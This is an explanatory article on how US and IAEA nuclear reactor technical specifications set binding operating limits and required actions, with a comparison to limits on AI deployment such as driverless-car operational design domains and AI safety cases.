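# Nuclear operating limits as a model for binding limits on AI deployment

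## What are nuclear technical specifications, and where do the limits come from?

Technical specifications are the operating limits and required actions in a US nuclear reactor's licence. They set bounds on quantities such as temperature and pressure, list the safety equipment that must be ready for use, and state what the operator must do, and how soon, if the plant is outside those bounds or the equipment is not ready. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, calls such rules operational limits and conditions. Developers and lawmakers have begun to write limits on how AI systems may be deployed. Reactor regulation is a detailed example they can use, because it has for more than fifty years set limits that bind operators and specify what to do after a breach.

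### Barriers, licence and safety analysis report

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the fragments are intensely radioactive. A series of physical barriers keeps them in. In an ordinary water-cooled reactor, the fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside sealed metal tubes, called the cladding. Water carries heat away from the tubes through a closed circuit of vessel and pipes, called the reactor coolant pressure boundary. The containment is a structure around this circuit, built to hold whatever gets through the inner barriers. Overheating is the main threat to the cladding, because very hot metal reacts with steam, which oxidises the metal and releases hydrogen. Shutting the reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat, which the plant must continue to remove.

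A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a power reactor in the United States. It must submit a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents the plant must withstand, called "design basis accidents". A standard example is the loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the normal supply can replace it. The company then proposes technical specifications derived from that analysis, and the NRC may add others. The governing rule is section 50.36 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), *Technical specifications*.

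### What the specifications contain

The outermost bounds are the safety limits, each of which applies to an important process variable and protects the integrity of a barrier. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down. Each safety limit has a safety system setting close to it, which is the value at which automatic protection acts. The applicant must choose that value so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the variable reaches the limit.

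A limiting condition for operation (LCO) sets the lowest capability or performance of equipment that safe operation requires. LCOs mostly concern whether equipment is ready to work. An emergency pump, for example, may stand idle all year without affecting any temperature or pressure in the reactor, yet the accident analysis depends on it. When the plant does not meet an LCO, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedial action that the specifications permit, normally within a set time.

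Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant meets the preceding requirements. For example, operators can test an idle pump by starting it. The remaining categories for an operating plant, design features and administrative controls, are less like limits. Design features include construction materials and geometric arrangements that would significantly affect safety if altered and that no other category covers. Administrative controls cover organisation, procedures, record-keeping, audit and reporting, so the licence governs the plant's management as well as its machinery.

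### How the limits nest

An annex to the IAEA's *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), safety guide SSG-70, illustrates the arrangement with the temperature of the fuel cladding in a pressurised water reactor. Operators monitor the coolant temperature, and the safety analysis report gives its correlation with the cladding temperature. From lowest to highest coolant temperature, the annex marks the range of steady operation, an alarm setting, the limit for normal operation, the safety system setting, and the value that corresponds to the cladding's safety limit.

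Suppose the temperature starts to climb. After a change of load it may reach the alarm level, and the operators bring it down before it reaches the limit for normal operation. A larger disturbance may raise it to that limit, but the operators still have some room to act before the automatic protection starts. If a control system malfunctions or somebody makes a mistake, the temperature can reach the safety system setting, which triggers the automatic protection. The temperature keeps rising for a while because the safety system takes time to have an effect, but it peaks below the safety limit. The IAEA does not exclude local fuel damage in this case. Only an accident more severe than the design basis accident would push the cladding past its safety limit. Significant releases of radioactive material then become possible, and the plant relies on further safety systems and on accident management.

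The spacing between these levels depends on the physics and on people's reaction times. The alarm is set far enough above the steady range that ordinary fluctuations don't keep setting it off. The limit for normal operation is higher than the alarm level to give operators time to respond. The gap between the safety system setting and the safety limit must allow for the delay before the protection takes effect. If the temperature can rise by *r* degrees a second and the protection takes *d* seconds to work, the setting must be at least *r* × *d* degrees below the safety limit, plus an allowance for errors in the instruments and the analysis. For example, a hypothetical rise of 5 degrees a second and a delay of 4 seconds would require a gap of 20 degrees before adding that allowance.

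Safety limits also have their own margin. The IAEA recommends setting them conservatively enough that exceeding only one of them does not lead to unacceptable consequences. It also recommends choosing them to protect the cladding and the coolant circuit. They do not cover the containment, because a leak there would make an accident worse but would not damage the fuel. Containment integrity therefore belongs among the limits for normal operation.

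### From accident analysis to limit

An LCO takes a little more work to derive than a temperature limit. For the loss-of-coolant accident, the applicant calculates what happens after the break and must show, among other things, that the cladding never gets hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would keep that figure in the main standard for emergency cooling. The calculation relies on emergency pumps delivering water. It must also show that the plant meets these requirements even if one component fails at the worst moment, which is why designers provide redundant equipment.

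In one sense, a technical specification is an assumption of the accident analysis turned into an instruction to the operator. For example, a plant may have two emergency cooling trains, each sufficient alone. The accident analysis assumes that one fails and relies on the other. If the operator has already taken one out for repair, a single failure during an accident would leave no emergency cooling, so the LCO requires both trains. The analysis also assumes a starting state for the reactor, such as a given power and coolant temperature, and it no longer applies if the plant runs hotter. Those starting values therefore become limits too.

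A limit can therefore be no better than the analysis behind it. The IAEA recommends that the operating organisation account for uncertainties in the analysis when it sets limits, and amend the report and the limits if tests of the new plant make this necessary. It also recommends reviewing the limits periodically, even if nobody has modified the plant, because equipment ages.

An applicant for a US licence must also submit a summary of the reasons, which engineers call the "bases", for all its specifications except those covering administrative controls. Under section 50.36, the bases do not become part of the specifications. The section does not explain why, but the practical benefit is fairly clear. The operator has to comply with a limit whatever anyone thinks of the argument for it. An inspector who finds one cooling train out of service can establish, without reopening the accident analysis,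 that the plant does not meet its LCO. Similarly, a better explanation of a limit does not by itself change the terms of the licence.

The reasons for the limits are not part of the binding text, but the IAEA recommends that a written justification for every limit be readily available, for example in the main control room. It wants plant staff to understand why observing the limits matters.

### Which items need an LCO

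A power reactor has an enormous number of parts, and the definition of an LCO does not settle which of them deserve one. "Required for safe operation" could describe a short list or almost the whole plant. Since 1995 the Code of Federal Regulations has supplied four criteria, and an item that meets any one of them must have an LCO:

1. Installed instruments that warn the control room when the reactor coolant pressure boundary has deteriorated badly. Leak detectors are the natural example.
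2. A process variable, design feature or operating restriction that serves as a starting condition in the analysis of an accident or disturbance threatening a barrier. The assumed coolant temperature is of this kind.
3. A structure, system or component on the "primary success path", meaning the chain of equipment that the analysis counts on to bring such an event under control. Emergency cooling pumps qualify.
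4. A structure, system or component whose importance for the public's health and safety has emerged from experience of running plants or from probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various chains of failure are and where they lead.

The second and third criteria draw on the safety analysis report. The fourth is there to catch anything that analysis missed or was not meant to cover.

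The rule's history suggests why the criteria are needed. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, issued the rule on 17 December 1968 and left unchanged the specifications in licences issued before 16 January 1969. If a licence designates no technical specifications, the rule treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications. Every description in that long document then becomes a licence term, whether or not it has much to do with safety. Any regulator of a complicated system will face a less extreme version of this problem. Each LCO requires tests and may force a shutdown, so a long undifferentiated list is expensive and diverts the operator's attention to things that hardly matter.

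The Commission added the criteria in July 1995, though section 50.36 does not include its reasons. The criteria replace an open-ended judgement about importance with a test that both applicants and regulators can apply. They set a minimum, and the Commission can include further specifications where it finds them appropriate. Holders of licences issued before 18 August 1995 do not have to propose changes to fit the criteria.

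### The international version

The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), numbered SSR-2/2 (Rev. 1), contains the corresponding international requirement. Paragraph 4.10 lists five elements: safety limits, limiting settings for safety systems, limits and conditions for normal operation, surveillance and testing requirements, and action statements for deviations from normal operation. The substance is close to the American list, but the items are grouped somewhat differently. The IAEA makes the operator's response a separate element, while section 50.36 includes it in the provisions on safety limits and LCOs. The IAEA list has no separate entries for design features or administrative controls.

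IAEA standards and American technical specifications differ most in their legal force. IAEA requirements use the word "shall", and its guides, including SSG-70, use "should", but neither is itself law in a member state. They bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Elsewhere they become binding when a government writes them into national regulation, as many have done. American technical specifications are part of the licence under which a company runs its reactor, so an operator that ignores them is in breach of that licence.

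The international guide is more useful than the American rule on how to write a limit. The IAEA recommends that limits be meaningful to the staff who apply them and use values that staff can measure or identify directly. Where that is impossible, the documentation should relate the limiting quantity to a measurable one through tables, diagrams or a method of calculation. The annex, for example, uses coolant temperature in place of cladding temperature. The wording should make clear whether a breach has occurred, and each limit should have surveillance requirements to verify compliance. A maximum coolant temperature at a stated power meets these criteria, while "keep the fuel adequately cooled" is a sensible aim but would not meet them.

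### Changes under way

The NRC now has a second set of rules for technical specifications. A final rule dated 30 March 2026 created part 53, a licensing route meant to work for any reactor technology. In place of a category named safety limits, its section 53.710, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, has limits on the inventory of radioactive material that could escape in an accident, and operating limits whose breach could lead to the failure of a required safety function. That wording suits designs without tubes of clad fuel, such as reactors that dissolve the fuel in molten salt.

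Section 53.710 also omits the four criteria in section 50.36 for deciding which items get an LCO. Instead, every item classified as safety-related gets an LCO and surveillance requirements. Equipment that matters for safety but falls outside that class comes under separate control measures, which the licensee must develop and follow but which are not technical specifications. A plant's binding limits therefore depend heavily on who classifies its equipment and how.

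A draft revision (DS532) of SSR-2/2, the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, has gone to member states for comment. It would require limits to include "appropriate margins" in proportion to the risks and uncertainties of novel designs and of equipment with limited operating experience. The operator of a first-of-a-kind system would start with conservative limits, then review and adjust them as experience accumulates. The draft gives no figures and does not require wider margins in every case. It would also add a sixth element to the list, organisational requirements such as minimum staffing, which would bring the IAEA's approach closer to the American administrative controls.

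In July 2026, the NRC proposed what it described as its most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades and opened the proposal to comment for 45 days (NRC, 2026). Chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the agency was aiming for Commission review of a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal does not amend section 50.36. Its instructions for part 50 are in numerical order and go from section 50.34, on the contents of applications, to section 50.46, on emergency cooling.

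The limits at individual plants could still change, because the NRC would change the analysis from which applicants derive them. New applicants would use a numerical frequency threshold to select their design basis events. Plants that adopt an alternative standard for emergency cooling would no longer have to assume a single failure when they analyse the largest pipe breaks. In the plant with two cooling trains, that assumption was the only reason for requiring the second. In the proposal, the NRC expressly anticipates changes to technical specifications that the alternative standard allows and the present one does not.

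## What must an operator do when equipment fails or a limit is exceeded?

When safety equipment in a reactor breaks down or needs maintenance, technical specifications usually give the operator a fixed time to return it to service, with extra checks in the meantime, and require a shutdown if the time runs out. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants, now in their fifth revision (2021), show how this works for one family of pressurised water reactors. They are a non-binding template, with brackets around the values that vary from plant to plant, and each plant's licence contains its own version.

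### One diesel generator out of service

Emergency pumps need electricity, which normally comes from the grid. If the grid fails, on-site diesel generators take over. LCO 3.8.1 therefore requires two separate grid circuits and two diesel generators to be operable.

This LCO applies in the first four of the template's six plant modes: power operation, startup, hot standby (the chain reaction has stopped, but the coolant is still at or above 350 °F, about 177 °C) and hot shutdown (the coolant is between 200 and 350 °F). A separate LCO covers power supplies in cold shutdown and refuelling.

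Suppose that at 8:00 on a Monday, with the reactor at full power, one diesel generator fails to start in its monthly test. The deadlines are counted from when a senior licensed operator on the shift determines that the plant does not meet the LCO. If the operator determines this immediately, the deadlines are as follows.

| Deadline | Hours elapsed | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|---|
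| Monday 9:00 | 1 | Checked that both grid circuits have power and that their breakers are in the right position; this check recurs every 8 hours |
| Tuesday 8:00 | 24 | Established that the second generator does not share the fault, or started it to show that it works |
| Thursday 8:00 | 72 | Repaired the first generator |
| Thursday 14:00 | 78 | If the repair failed, reached hot standby |
| Thursday 20:00 | 84 | Reached hot shutdown |

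The checks cover what the plant now depends on more heavily. For example, if water in the fuel stopped one engine, the other may have the same problem. If the mechanics finish the repair at 11:00 on Thursday, three hours into the shutdown, the operator may stop shutting down and return to power.

The operator must also check whether the failure is more dangerous because other equipment is out of service. Suppose the broken generator backs up cooling pump A, and pump B, which does the same job, is out for maintenance. If the grid failed, pump A would have no power, so neither pump would run. The operator has four hours from discovering such a combination to resolve it. After that, the operator must declare pump A inoperable too, although nothing is wrong with the pump itself, and follow the stricter rules for losing both pumps.

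The time allowed for repair shrinks as more power sources fail. It is 72 hours for one generator or one grid circuit, 24 hours for both grid circuits, 12 hours for one of each, and 2 hours for both generators. If three of the four sources fail, the operator must immediately follow the general shutdown rule, LCO 3.0.3.

During those 72 hours the plant lacks some of the redundancy that its accident analysis assumed. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all power reactor licensees, describes the repair time as a temporary relaxation of the rule that the plant must withstand any single failure. The letter already gives 72 hours as the repair time for one diesel generator.

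Temporary repair times are for plants that are already running, so an operator generally may not start up a reactor while relying on one. The template makes an exception for operators who first assess the risk, but LCO 3.8.1 excludes diesel generators from that exception.

Time limits on repairs can also leave a loophole. Suppose one item fails, then a second, and the operator repairs the first just before its time limit expires, but the first then fails again. The NRC acknowledges that a plant could keep alternating between listed conditions in this way and run indefinitely without ever meeting the LCO. The template therefore requires administrative controls that cap how long any unbroken period of non-compliance can last.

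### When no listed action fits

The 1980 letter also explains why a general shutdown rule is necessary. Most LCOs have instructions only for the loss of a single component or train, because the possible combinations of failures are too numerous to list. The general rule, LCO 3.0.3, applies when the specifications provide no action for the situation, when the operator has not completed the action they provide, or when an action refers the operator to LCO 3.0.3.

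The operator then has one hour to begin shutting down. The plant must be in hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37, all counted from the start of that first hour. The operator may stop the shutdown if a repair brings the plant back within a listed condition whose time has not expired. The 1980 version required a pressurised water reactor to be in hot standby within one hour rather than 7, but the deadline for cold shutdown was the same 37 hours.

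The industry has sought a longer delay. In *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback*, Mann (2021) argued for a change called TSTF-585 on behalf of the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group that proposes amendments to the NRC's templates. Most of the equipment involved is on standby, so its loss does not disturb a running plant, but a rapid shutdown puts many systems through a large change while staff work under time pressure. Mann counted 52 immediate shutdowns that specifications had required in about 1,000 reactor-years, or roughly one every 19 years for each reactor. Operators completed only about half of the shutdowns they began under LCO 3.0.3. This is decent evidence that many of these faults take only hours to resolve, but it does not measure the risk of staying at full power without the equipment during those hours.

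The 2021 draft would have allowed 24 hours if the failure was unplanned and the operator assessed and managed the risk. The NRC's *Summary of November 13, 2024, Public Meeting with the TSTF* records that agency staff and the task force went through scenarios of how a plant would apply a later draft. The NRC has since approved Revision 5 of the change, according to the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025). Approving a template does not change any plant's licence, so each plant must apply for its own amendment. The NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026) records that the operator of the Callaway plant in Missouri has applied. The one-hour rule still applies at plants without the amendment.

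LCO 3.0.3 works only if the operator knows that the plant does not meet an LCO. The IAEA also recommends that the operational limits and conditions include a general rule for cases where staff do not understand the state of the plant, cannot tell whether it is within its limits, or see it behave in a way nobody predicted. In any of these cases, staff should bring the plant to a safe state without delay, without first having to show that it has breached a limit.

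### Operability and testing

Equipment is operable only if it can perform its specified safety function and has the power, cooling, controls, lubrication and other support it needs to do so. A pump in working order is therefore inoperable if it has lost the cooling water it needs.

Taken literally, this definition means that one failed cooling-water train could make many pumps inoperable and start a separate clock for each. The template avoids this by requiring the operator to follow only the actions for the failed support system. The operator must also check whether the failures together have removed an entire safety function. If they have, the operator must also follow the actions for losing that function.

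In 1980, equipment counted as operable only if its "normal and emergency" power sources were both operable, so one failed diesel generator made everything it backed up count as inoperable. The NRC had to add a special provision to undo that result. The current definition requires only "normal or emergency" power, and the four-hour rule about pumps A and B deals with the remaining danger.

Under the template's surveillance requirements, staff start each diesel generator every 31 days and run it for at least an hour at high load. Every 184 days they check that it reaches the right voltage and frequency within 10 seconds. Every 18 months they simulate a loss of grid power and check that the generator starts by itself and powers the emergency equipment. Plants may instead set their own intervals under a programme in their specifications.

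If a generator fails a test, or staff learn between tests that it would fail one, the plant does not meet the LCO. The rules are more lenient when a test is late. Staff may exceed the normal interval by up to 25%, which extends 31 days to almost 39. If they then discover that they have missed the test, they may delay declaring the LCO unmet for up to 24 hours or one further full interval, whichever is longer. They must reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and they must evaluate and manage the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours. A forgotten monthly test could therefore remain undone for another 31 days with the reactor at full power. This delay rests on the presumption that untested equipment still works, which seems reasonable for a machine with a long record of passing.

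More testing is not always safer. In May 2025 the NRC approved removing a test, typically due every ten years, in which staff start all the redundant diesel generators at once. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group notes that the test temporarily makes them all inoperable.

### After an exceeded safety limit

An operator who exceeds a safety limit may not keep the plant at full power while fixing the problem. The Westinghouse template sets safety limits on, among other things, the temperature at the centre of the fuel (5,080 °F, or about 2,800 °C, for fresh fuel) and the coolant pressure. If the plant exceeds one of these limits while running, the operator must bring it back within the limit and put it in hot standby within one hour. If the coolant pressure exceeds its limit when the reactor is already shut down, the operator has five minutes to correct it.

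Restarting is also harder after a breach of a safety limit than after an equipment failure. An operator that has repaired a diesel generator can return the plant to power without asking anyone's permission. After a breach of a safety limit, section 50.36 requires the company to notify the NRC, review what happened and record the cause and the corrective action. The reactor may not run again until the NRC authorises it. The IAEA also recommends an evaluation and an approval before restart, but under the plant's own procedures, so the approval need not come from the regulator.

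It makes sense to treat the two cases differently, because an unmet LCO generally means the plant has lost some protection against an accident that has not happened, while an exceeded safety limit means a barrier may already be damaged. Exceeding a safety limit also suggests that something is wrong with the plant or the analysis, because the automatic protection should have acted first.

### Calculating the repair time from the risk

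A fixed time of 72 hours stays the same even when several other items in the plant are out of service. The NRC therefore lets some plants calculate a longer time from the actual risk. These plants follow NEI 06-09, a guide from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The NRC has accepted the guide with conditions.

The calculation uses the plant's probabilistic risk assessment. Let *F*₀ be the estimated frequency of core damage per year with the equipment available, *F*₁ the frequency with it out of service, and *T* the time in that condition, in years. The added probability of core damage is then

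(*F*₁ − *F*₀) × *T*.

NEI 06-09 sets a budget of 0.00001 for this quantity. If losing the item raises the frequency by 0.0001 a year, the budget lasts for 0.00001 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.1 years, or 36.5 days, but the time may never exceed 30 days, so the 30-day cap applies. If the rise were ten times as large, the budget would last 3.65 days, slightly longer than the fixed 72 hours. A second, tighter budget of 0.000001 applies to the probability of a large early release of radioactive material, and the operator must use whichever limit comes first.

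The operator must recalculate the deadline when the plant changes. Suppose the rise is 0.0001 a year for ten days, then becomes 0.0005 when another component fails. The first ten days have used about 0.0000027 of the budget. The remaining 0.0000073 will last a little over five days, so the deadline moves from day 30 to about day 15. The operator must do this calculation before making a planned change. After an unexpected failure, the operator must do it within 12 hours or the original fixed completion time, whichever is shorter. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for boiling-water reactors, adds that a plant may not use a calculated time to voluntarily disable every train of a required system.

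The calculated time depends on the risk model. If the model omits a way in which the equipment can fail, the time may be too long, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake. The 30-day cap limits the consequences of such a mistake. Under a more recent amendment, the calculation must also cover listed hazards such as floods and fires, and a plant needs the NRC's approval before changing how it assesses them.

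The NRC's own review of these programmes has gone wrong once. In November 2016 the NRC suspended its approval of TSTF-505, the industry's template for calculated times, because its staff had found, while reviewing applications from individual plants, that the template did not reflect the conditions they had attached to NEI 06-09. A revised version has since replaced it, accompanied by the NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*.

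### Lawful departures from a limit

A company that considers a limit wrong or impractical can apply for a licence amendment. The NRC publishes notice of the application, and people may comment or request a hearing. In one monthly notice, the NRC (2026) allowed about a month for comments and two months for hearing requests. If the agency finds that an amendment involves "no significant hazards consideration", it may put the change into effect immediately, even while a hearing request is pending.

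Under enforcement discretion, the limit stays in place, but the NRC agrees not to enforce it for a time. In guidance that Mann quotes, the NRC reasons that a reactor is safest either at power or in cold shutdown, and that the transition between them can add risk. Insisting on compliance might therefore cause an unnecessary shutdown with no benefit to health or safety. Mann adds that a company is unlikely to obtain this relief within the one hour that LCO 3.0.3 allows, which was one of the arguments for TSTF-585.

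In an emergency, there may be no time to ask the regulator for permission. Section 50.54(x) of the federal code therefore lets an operator depart from a licence condition or technical specification, but only if this is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Keeping the plant running to avoid losing money would not qualify. At least a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

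### Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, a pressurised water reactor in Ohio, ran for a long time in breach of a simple limit, although nobody there used any of these exceptions. Its specifications allowed no pressure boundary leakage, which the NRC defines as leakage through a fault in a component body, pipe wall or vessel wall. If the operator found any, the plant had to be in hot standby within 6 hours and cold shutdown within 36.

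In 2001 operators of plants other than Davis-Besse found cracks in the nozzles that carry the control-rod drives through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August the NRC asked operators of the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its spring refuelling shutdown. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant sooner, but accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002.

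Workers discovered the damage in March. The coolant contains boric acid, and coolant leaking from a cracked nozzle had corroded a cavity through more than six inches of steel in the lid. At that spot, only the stainless steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the pressurized coolant.

The limit was clear enough, but the clock for a required action normally starts when somebody discovers the problem, and nobody had established that this leak existed. Davis-Besse's total unexplained leakage had stayed below a separate limit of one gallon a minute, so the routine measurements did not force a shutdown. In September 2002, the NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force described other signs, including boric acid deposits on the lid and filters in the containment's radiation monitors that kept clogging with rust particles. Plant staff had cleaned or replaced the affected parts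 without tracing the cause.

The postponement was a separate failure that involved the regulator. In December 2002 the NRC's Office of the Inspector General concluded that the agency had let the plant run past the end of 2001 largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman disputed this. The Inspector General also found that the agency appeared to want absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant down. When a plant's state is uncertain, the IAEA's present rule instead requires proof that the plant is within its limits. In the autumn of 2001 nobody could have shown, without an inspection, that Davis-Besse was meeting its leakage limit.

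## Which limits on AI deployment resemble nuclear operating limits?

Among current rules on AI deployment, permits for driverless cars probably come closest to nuclear operating limits. They specify where and in what conditions a car may drive itself, require it to reach a safe state when it cannot continue, and require a public authority to approve changes. Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, include some of these features but rarely combine them or make them binding.

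### Who makes the comparison

No published proposal appears to draft an LCO for an AI system. Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology usually focus on other topics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Most of the review concerns the early history of the bomb, strategy between rival states, and international agreements. Newer works address domestic safety regulation, but their lessons are about risk management, the powers of regulators, liability and incident reporting. One proposal among them would require developers to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds, which resembles the safety analysis behind a reactor's licence more than the operating rules derived from that analysis.

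*Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety* (Cha, 2024) draws directly on the IAEA's safety regulations, but mainly as a model for international rules. Hatz lists Cha among those who see promise in an agency that sets standards and promotes cooperation, and also among those who warn that fast-changing software is harder to monitor than nuclear material. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on companies' internal use of AI, cites several NRC licensing rules, including the one on the contents of applications.

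*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses the phrase "safe operating limit". The paper sets a ceiling on capability, *C* ≤ *C*max, above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Below the ceiling, the breadth of access *X*, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (anyone may download the model anonymously), may not exceed a bound *B*. This bound falls as the system becomes more capable, more autonomous or more consequential in its use, and rises with demonstrated safety. It reaches zero at *C*max.

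The paper suggests estimating capability from training compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities, but it gives no value of *C*max on any of these scales and describes its curves as illustrative. A developer therefore could not use the model to tell whether a particular system exceeds the limit. The model also specifies no remedial action with a deadline, so it uses the terms of an operating limit but includes little of the mechanism.

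### Operational design domains

Automated driving has a more practical version of the idea, the operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which an automated system should work properly. For a car, these may include the type of road, the speed, the weather, the time of day and the boundaries of a mapped area. A system that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so evidence of its safety in the first setting does not carry over to the others.

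The car has to detect when it is about to leave its ODD, or when a fault means it can no longer drive safely inside it. It compares its position with the permitted map and uses sensors to check for conditions such as heavy rain or fog. Its response depends on its level of automation, as defined by the engineering society SAE International. At level 3 the car prompts a person to take over. At level 4 it must reach a minimal risk condition without relying on a person. This is a stable state that reduces the risk of a crash, often reached by pulling over and stopping.

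A self-driving car's operational design domain (ODD) roughly corresponds to the starting conditions in a reactor's accident analysis, because the safety argument holds only within it. The car's minimal risk condition corresponds to a reactor shutdown. The main practical difference is the time available to respond. A reactor operator may have 72 hours to repair a diesel generator, while a car that loses a sensor at 60 miles an hour has seconds, so engineers must build the required action into the car.

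California makes the ODD a condition of a permit. A company that wants to deploy driverless cars for the public must apply to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, the company must describe the ODD and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The cars must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, and the company must keep a communication link with them. The company needs the DMV's approval before it adds a city or starts driving in fog.

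From July 2026, a state law, Assembly Bill 1777, also requires the company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes when emergency officials send a message marking it off, for example around a fire. This closely resembles a required action and completion time, although the trigger is an official's message rather than a failure in the car.

An accident in San Francisco in October 2023 exposed a weakness in the arrangement. A car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The street was within the area where Cruise had permission to drive, so enforcing the ODD would not have prevented the injury. Pulling over, which was supposed to make the situation safer, caused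 some of the injury. Mann argues against hasty reactor shutdowns for a similar reason, that changing to a safer state can itself be dangerous. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the accident.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending operational design domains (ODDs) to AI in general. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every possible use. Khlaaf argued that assessors of general models were attempting something like certifying a generic vehicle, and that the number of applications made this intractable. Khlaaf's view was that they should define the use first and then judge the risks within it.

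The proposed ODD has five categories: the application; the people who use the system or are affected by it; the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the interface; legally protected characteristics, such as age and disability; and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these, list the hazards, and rate each hazard by its probability and severity. They then add safety measures and repeat the rating until no undesirable risk remains. Khlaaf treated estimating those probabilities as an open problem for other research.

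This would give an AI system something like the beginnings of a safety analysis report, but not yet technical specifications, because Khlaaf used the ODD to organise an assessment and did not set out what an operator must do once the system leaves it. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) goes further in that direction. It describes a way to derive an ODD from data, mainly for cars and aircraft. The same mathematical description of the boundary can then be used to monitor the system and warn before it leaves its domain.

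A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a type that includes both a limit and a response. It claims safety only inside a tested envelope, and only if the system halts, reduces its functions or hands over to a person when it detects that it is outside. This works like an ODD with a minimal risk condition. However, at most 10% of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed linked safety claims to operational monitoring and governance actions.

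*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses a hypothetical AI system with access to an email inbox. The organisation that deploys it decides which permissions are acceptable, and should reconsider them if a more capable model replaces the old one or if the inbox starts to hold more confidential messages. The deployer makes this decision alone, whereas a comparable change at a nuclear plant might also require a licence amendment.

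### How nuclear regulators would bound AI

Nuclear regulators have had to consider AI as a component of the plants they oversee. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) is their fullest joint statement and sets out principles from the Canadian, British and American agencies (CNSC, ONR and NRC). It is not a requirement or formal guidance, and it proposes no new technical specifications for AI.

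The regulators sort uses of AI by how much autonomy the system has and how serious its failure would be. The hardest cases combine high autonomy with serious consequences, because people may not have time to check an output before the plant acts on it. Even an apparently harmless use can affect safety. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine, which then trips more often. This trips the reactor more often and puts extra demand on its safety systems.

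According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, there is currently no method to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also expect that testing alone could not give significant assurance for most AI systems, because they have too many possible internal states. This is a serious gap because the nuclear industry calculates risk from component failure rates. Engineers commonly grade safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a four-level scale on which a function at the third level may fail on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands. Engineers cannot place an AI component on that scale without an estimate of its failure probability.

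The regulators suggest using conventional software or hardware to limit what the AI receives and what it may output. If every output inside the permitted range is safe, the plant does not have to rely on the AI choosing well. For example, if an AI controller requested a dangerous setting ten times a year, and an independent limiter failed to block one such request in 1,000, a dangerous setting would get through 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 times a year, or about once a century. The calculation requires a rough upper bound on the AI's errors, a limiter that fails independently, and a known range of safe settings. Where conventional technology cannot prevent the consequences of the AI's errors, the regulators think it would be very hard to justify using AI at all.

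Adelard, a safety consultancy, keeps this approach in later work for the British regulator. Its *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) recommends analysing the hazards of the whole system, including its human supervisors, before those of the AI component. It generally assumes that the model stops learning before deployment. If the model kept learning, the operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

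*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) connects the regulators' principles to a "safety wrapper", a software module that enforces operating constraints. Its developers used formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, to show that the module changes mode within set deadlines. If an assumption in the safety argument fails, the affected part of the argument reopens automatically. The deadlines serve a similar purpose to completion times, but they are properties of the software rather than duties under a licence.

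### Four kinds of limit compared

The EU AI Act, frontier safety frameworks and recent US proposals cover a much wider range of systems than driving permits do. The AI Act places its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for such uses.

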